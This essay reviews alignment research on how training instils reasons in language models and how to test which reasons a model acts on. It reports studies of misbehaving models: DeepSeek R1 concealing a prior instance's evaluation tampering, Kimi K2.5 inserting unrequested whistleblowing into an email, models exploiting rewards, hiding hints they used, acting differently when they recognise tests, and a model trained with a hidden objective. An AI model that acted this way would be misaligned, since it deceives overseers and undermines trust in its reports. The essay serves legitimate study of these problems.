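Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes trying both methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations that displayed the desired traits improved the model on all four of the team's safety tests. Training on documents helped on most of them, but only after many weeks of attempts that failed or damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably display them in conversation.

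The team also found that a model can still learn spurious features when it is trained on text about good behaviour. To teach the model to take the initiative only when appropriate, they trained it on examples in which it asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

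In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough independent test and confirmed the main results on agentic misalignment. They measured harmful behaviour rates of 3% and 11% in the models Li and colleagues had released after training on documents and examples, close to the published 5% and 7%. When they retrained Qwen2.5 themselves, the rate was 6%.

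The cheese result held up less well. Baines and colleagues tried it on six models and asked whether documents and cheese conversations achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, the test is whether

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}} > 0$$

Suppose a model scores 0.40 with neither the documents nor the cheese conversations, 0.45 with only the conversations, 0.50 with only the documents, and 0.70 with both. The documents then raise the score by 0.25 when the conversations follow and by 0.10 when they don't. The difference of 0.15 means the documents have changed what the model learns from the conversations. If the model scored 0.55 with both, the difference would be 0, and the documents would only have slightly increased its preference for the value, regardless of the training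 that followed.

Six of the twelve measurements were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for American values but not for affordability, and the model Nemo showed the reverse. Baines and colleagues did not have all the original data and scoring code, and trained each version only once, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. But the effect seems too unreliable for a designer to count on.

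### A few examples to the contrary

Baines and colleagues also built a test in an invented world, where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Another described clerks who follow a charter, which sets out who qualifies and gives priority to crews with fewer voyages that year. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew.

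When the charter later conflicted with cost, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about costs. As in the original cheese experiment, the examples fit both motives, and what the model had read determined which one it acted on.

Then they replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed its charter only 13% of the time, although it had trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. The second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

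This is less surprising than the difference in quantity suggests, because the 164 assignments were the only ones in the fine-tuning that bore on which motive was wanted. A few well-chosen cases can therefore help a lot, as they did for the assistant with two tendencies. But the same sensitivity means that a few mistaken rewards, if designers don't notice them, could undo what a model has learned from reading.

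The effect of the documents was more robust in the agentic tests, but contrary examples still weakened it. When 2% of the examples for Qwen2.5 contradicted the spec, harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% in models trained on the documents, compared with 65% in models that were not. With 20% contrary examples, it reached 67% even in models trained on the documents, about the same as with no such training.

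Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they had read about but never practised. They fine-tuned models on assignments that depended on five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

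They take this as a sign that the method is unreliable for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate. They may be right, but the experiment is a poor test of explanations. The text behind the documents presents exact adherence to the charter as the clerks' ultimate aim, without arguing for the individual clauses. A clerk who knew only that the charter must be obeyed would have to remember the clause about crews taking turns, whereas one who knew the reason for it might work out what to do in a case the examples had not covered. The result therefore fits Li and colleagues' finding that bare rules generalise less well.

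### What happens when rewards come afterwards

Almost all of these results come from training on documents and supervised fine-tuning. Companies usually also train their models with reinforcement learning, which could strengthen, leave unchanged or replace the reasons a model has learned.

*Model Spec Midtraining* reports no test of this. Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage might disappear with large amounts of training on reasoning, since enough examples with reasoning could already match it.

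Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a smaller Claude model. They trained three of four versions on documents about the constitution, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The three versions trained on the documents started ahead and stayed ahead. This is encouraging, but the rewards were for harmless behaviour, which the documents also promoted. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in tasks that encourage it. They write that companies also need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

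The results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are less favourable. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents depicting AI systems that behave well, and another on documents depicting systems that behave badly. It then trained both to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The first copy still did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. But in realistic tests of the models as agents, the two copies behaved no differently on average from each other or from a third copy trained on neither set.

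This is evidence that what a model reads can lose its effect after enough training on other things. It is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues' method. OpenAI's documents described what AI systems did in fictional scenarios and why, but did not explain principles the model was meant to hold. The company also left out all safety training, so no later examples connected the documents to the model's own conduct. Li and colleagues had found that documents achieve much less without such examples.

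Baines and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They trained models on the same ambiguous assignments by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, reading about the charter increased charter-following by 34%. After reinforcement learning without a chain of thought, the increase was 8%, and all the models chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than not. The rewards were correct in every assignment and never favoured price over the charter. Choosing the cheapest crew may have been easier to discover by trial and error, because it takes one comparison and following the charter takes several.

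Reinforcement learning does not always favour the narrower motive. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and that the improvements persisted when people or programs tried to provoke bad behaviour. So rewards that cover varied situations can make good conduct generalise widely, and written reasons are not the only way to achieve this.

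Baines and colleagues also looked at models that reasoned before choosing a crew. The model that had read about the charter often used the charter's rules to narrow down the candidates, and sometimes quoted phrases it could have seen only in the documents, but it still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

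## How can one tell which reasons a trained system acts on?

Baines and colleagues could not have seen that their model was choosing by price if they had not given it assignments in which the charter and the price favoured different crews. When several motives would have earned the same reward, we cannot tell from good behaviour under that reward which motive produced it. We have to find situations in which the motives lead to different actions, or look for another kind of evidence.

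### Would it have acted differently?

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of reasons-responsiveness helps here. They developed it to work out what kind of control makes people morally responsible for what they do. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) holds fixed how the action came about, which he calls its mechanism, and asks whether the agent would respond suitably if the reasons were different. The mechanism is usually ordinary practical reasoning. If a neurosurgeon secretly stimulates someone's brain, a different mechanism is at work, so we can't learn anything about the first one from what the person does then.

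In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) describe the two abilities this involves. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn them into choices. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50, but would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. Something would be badly wrong if you would not have recognised the same reason at $6 million, so Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to follow an understandable pattern. For reactivity, they require only one possible scenario in which you recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it.

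*Against Coercion* (2026) applies this account to language models and claims that current ones arguably show some reasons-responsiveness. That may well be true, but it doesn't tell us which reasons they respond to. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't recognise yours. A programming assistant might likewise respond to deadlines and instructions but not to whether its code works. To find out, we need to vary the reason we are interested in and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes suitably.

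Tests should also check that conduct stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others, which recommends varying both relevant and irrelevant considerations. For example, planning a surprise party usually makes it acceptable to deceive one's spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. According to the paper, some models have given opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open response.

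Such changes in conduct are evidence that an agent acts for a reason, but they cannot define acting for a reason. Fischer and Ravizza's condition for reactivity requires the agent to do otherwise "for that reason", so it already assumes the idea. Richard, who could not help favouring his rich subordinate, would have behaved differently if he had thought her poor, even though her wealth was not his reason for favouring her.

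### Four kinds of patch

Suppose we hand the programming assistant a patch and let it either submit the patch or keep working. We vary whether the patch works and whether it passes the tests. We also supply records of people using the patched program, so that the assistant can work out whether the patch works without relying on the tests. The figures below are invented, and give the share of cases in which each of two assistants submits the patch:

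| Does the patch work? | Does it pass the tests? | Assistant A submits | Assistant B submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 96% | 96% |
| yes | no | 84% | 14% |
| no | yes | 14% | 84% |
| no | no | 4% | 4% |

If the tests were always right in training, training included only the cases in the first and last rows. The assistants behave identically in those rows and differ in the middle ones. For assistant A, making the patch work raises the rate by 82 points when the tests pass and by 80 when they fail, an average of 81. Making the tests pass raises it by an average of only 11. For assistant B, the two averages are reversed.

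Before concluding that B acts on the test results, we should check that it knows which patches work. An assistant that wanted to help users but could not understand the records would sensibly rely on the tests. So we could ask B, in a separate conversation, to predict whether each patch will work. If it predicts correctly and still submits the broken ones, it is receptive to the relevant reasons, and the difference lies in what moves it to act.

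Averages can also mislead. Suppose one assistant's rates, in the order of the table, are 96%, 10%, 10% and 4%, and another's are 96%, 50%, 50% and 4%. Each factor has an average effect of 46 points in both assistants, but the first rarely submits a patch unless it both works and passes, while the second gives each consideration some weight of its own.

Assistant A's results show that it responds to whether the code works, or to something that goes with working code. It might be acting on the users' need, on the praise that working code attracts, or on a liking for tidy solutions. To separate the users' need from the other two, we could add programs that nobody uses, much as an empty town would separate Kant's prudent merchant from the honest one. Each such test rules out only the alternative explanations that somebody thought to test.

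Even an ideal set of results would leave open whether A regards the users' need as a reason, because the table shows only which facts affect what the assistant does. Dung suggests in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that intentional agency may require the ability to represent one's reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them.

### Helping across a desert

An older experiment varied how much an agent had to give up to perform an action, instead of the reasons for it. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) start from a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. We could lengthen his shifts and see whether he keeps coming. They expected someone acting for a moral reason to be less sensitive to such increases. But he might be insensitive to them in everything he does, so they proposed checking whether the moral behaviour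 persists as the sacrifice grows while a morally neutral behaviour falls away.

They built a simulated world with two agents. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it, but can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, and only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs succeed. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit that the short one has tried and failed to pick, and dropping it for the short one to eat. A strip of desert separates the yellow fruit from the red. The wider the desert, the more time the tall agent loses by helping, since nothing grows there.

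The tall agent's reward includes a penalty for getting too far ahead:

$$r' = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is a running total in which rewards count for less and less as they get older. If the tall agent's total is 10 and the short agent's is 2, the tall agent loses 6 points at that step when $\beta$ is 0.75, and 2 points when $\beta$ is 0.25. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with $\beta$ at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts up to 15 units wide, then tested them on deserts up to 20 units wide.

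As the desert widened, the agent with the highest $\beta$ consistently helped more than the middle one, and the agent with the lowest stopped helping. But the researchers did not run the morally neutral comparison, so they say they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. The agent with the highest $\beta$ may just be inflexible. The researchers even doubt that their agents would notice and act differently if the short agent were removed.

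Even with the missing comparison, another difficulty would remain. The tall agents were rewarded for closing the gap, and the agent with the most to gain kept helping longest. A volunteer who is desperate to impress his date will also put up with long shifts. Making it harder to help measures how strong a motive is, but finding out what the motive is requires a different test, such as seeing whether the volunteer keeps working after his date is sent home.

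Researchers have since tested language models with penalties of varying size. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) reports that four of nine models gave up points once the stipulated pain or pleasure passed a threshold. The paper suggests that safety training may explain why some models ignored the size of the pain penalty, so their indifference may reveal little about their motives. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), models rated themselves less willing to help when helping required a sacrifice, but these self-ratings don't establish how the models would act.

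### Removing one reason at a time

More recent work comes closer to the test with four patches. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the company's drones to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the review with mundane content.

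They then removed possible reasons one at a time. Replacing the surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles cut the rate to 35%. Stating that investors faced no risk cut it to 54%, and adding an assessment that the operations were legal cut it to 56%. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference on its own, but a difference of 16 percentage points once other reasons had been removed. A test that varies one factor at a time can miss a reason when another is enough to produce the behaviour without it.

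The ethical content had the largest effect, but the recipient mattered too. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that ethical concern about the surveillance was the main driver. They infer that protecting people with money at stake was also a reason, since a model moved only by ethics would disclose more evenly. This is plausible but not conclusive, because telling a reporter what is in an internal document breaches confidentiality in a way that telling the board does not, so the low rate for reporters could reflect a reason against disclosure. Aditya and Gerson say the main weakness of their method is that it is hard to know what an edit has changed, and changing the recipient changes several reasons at once.

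In another of their cases, DeepSeek R1 found a note from a previous instance of itself, which had tampered with an evaluation to keep models from being used in autonomous weapons. Asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering 46.9% of the time. The obvious motive, concern about weapons, does not account for that rate, which fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer with the same concern. R1 often wrote in its reasoning that it should be consistent with its earlier self. When the researchers repeatedly regenerated such sentences to remove them, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

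*Model Incrimination*, an ICML paper, turns this approach into a procedure in which researchers read the chain of thought for hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. It concludes that frontier models exploit rewards strategically while weaker ones do not. Nobody has an independent record of why a model acted, so the paper relies on agreement between different experiments.

### When the system recognises the test

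All these experiments depend on the system behaving as it would elsewhere. In Fischer's terms, the mechanism has to stay the same. If a system recognises a test and considers what the testers want to see, the test has triggered a different mechanism.

Suppose assistant B recognises three-quarters of the cases in which the tests are wrong, and handles those perfectly to look good. In the rest it behaves as before. It will then submit about 79% of the patches that work but fail the tests, and 21% of those that pass but don't work. These invented rates are close to assistant A's 84% and 14%, although B's motive has not changed. The problem is worst in the cases we need to tell the two assistants apart, because a patch that works but fails its tests is unusual and may look like a trap.

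Bad behaviour in a test can also be misleading if the model recognises the test. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated tests as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. Its behaviour in those tests is weak evidence of how it would act if it believed that people could get hurt.

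Aditya and Gerson distinguish noticing that a setting is artificial from working out what it measures, since only the second lets a model tailor its behaviour to the result. In fewer than 10% of runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test, and it behaved almost identically in those runs and the others. This is reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

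### What models say about their reasons

Asking a system for its reasons takes much less work than running experiments on it. To check the reasons it gives, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint is probably why, and an honest account of its reasons should mention it.

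Models often use a hint without mentioning it. In a 2025 study by Chen and others, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning to reason acknowledged the hints they used at rates often below 20%. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to, the models learned to do so almost always, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings of models that denied seeing any hint while using one.

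It also matters whether one reads a model's thinking or the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which 12 openly available reasoning models followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of them, the thinking and the answer diverged over the hint. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so a finding about one model's honesty may not apply to another.

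A model's stated reasons can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps to predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease in only one of two patients who differ just in age, its explanation should mention age. The paper finds that models' explanations of themselves help with prediction more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. It also finds that 5–15% of these self-explanations are egregiously misleading. These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can be informative about most things and still omit a clue that the model was not supposed to use.

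A chain of thought could be better evidence of a model's reasons than a later explanation, since it may help to produce the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it determines the answer, includes everything in the prompt that matters to the answer, and would change the answer if altered. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides evidence on the last requirement by inserting reasoning that favoured the model's second choice. The model always switched when its existing preference was below 0.7 on the paper's scale, and switched 62.5% of the time when the preference was at least 0.95. Neutral sentences changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

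So the written reasoning often influences the action, but it can still omit what shaped the reasoning. Assistant B might look for an argument in favour of any patch that passes the tests, write that the patch will help users, and then submit it because of that argument. Deleting the argument would change what Assistant B did, even though the test result had led it to write the argument.

Moral language is especially poor evidence of the reasons a model acts on. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas and graded their justifications on a psychological scale of moral development. Nearly all the justifications appealed to universal principles, which put them at the top of the scale, where few human adults score. They hardly varied between dilemmas, and in some models they did not match the action chosen. Kimi K2.5's statements also depended on how the researchers asked.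 In notes explaining its edits, it cited investor protection in every case and ethics in 84%, but when it had to rank its motives, it put human rights first most often. We can put some trust in the ranking because it agreed with the experiments.

Training may improve models' self-reports. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models became much better at predicting the effect of removing hints, although their training had included no hints. Such training makes self-reports more useful as forecasts, but we would still need experiments to know when to believe them.

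### Looking inside the model

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If researchers could read a model's objective from them, it would matter less what text the model produced or whether it detected a test.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They had trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and it had learned from examples to exploit many of these errors. It also exploited others that the examples had not covered, as one would expect if its objective were to score well with reward models in general. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

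This is the most direct success so far at finding a trained-in objective, but it was only partly due to internal evidence, since searching the training data also exposed the objective. The teams also knew there was something to find. Narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so an objective that grew out of ordinary rewards may be much harder to detect.

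Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading activations, chosen because each had helped in earlier exercises of this type. Their automated system looked for odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. Another model then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour, and it did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the researchers think the tools may work better on sophisticated ones, such as deceiving a grader. For now, they advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive only.

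A model can represent a fact without acting on it. Assistant B may well represent that a patch is broken while submitting it because it passes. To find out what a representation does, researchers have to change it and watch the behaviour, which is hard to do cleanly. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) tried to edit two models' activations so that the models would judge moral dilemmas as if somebody had suggested that the writer was in the wrong. Edits that closely reconstructed the activations did not necessarily reproduce the matching judgements, but edits trained to match the models' outputs reproduced them better.

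*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) holds that such methods cannot yet confirm that a model's verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. If they improve, they could test the assistant's reasons on an ordinary task, where a patch both works and passes, which a purely behavioural test cannot do. Suppose researchers found one pattern of activity in the assistant that occurs when a patch works and another that occurs when it passes. They could suppress each pattern during the task and see which change stops the assistant from submitting the patch. The task would contain nothing unusual for the assistant to recognise. The researchers would still have to establish what each pattern represents. The first might represent code that works or code that a reviewer would approve of, and they would need some patches that work but that reviewers reject to tell these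 apart.
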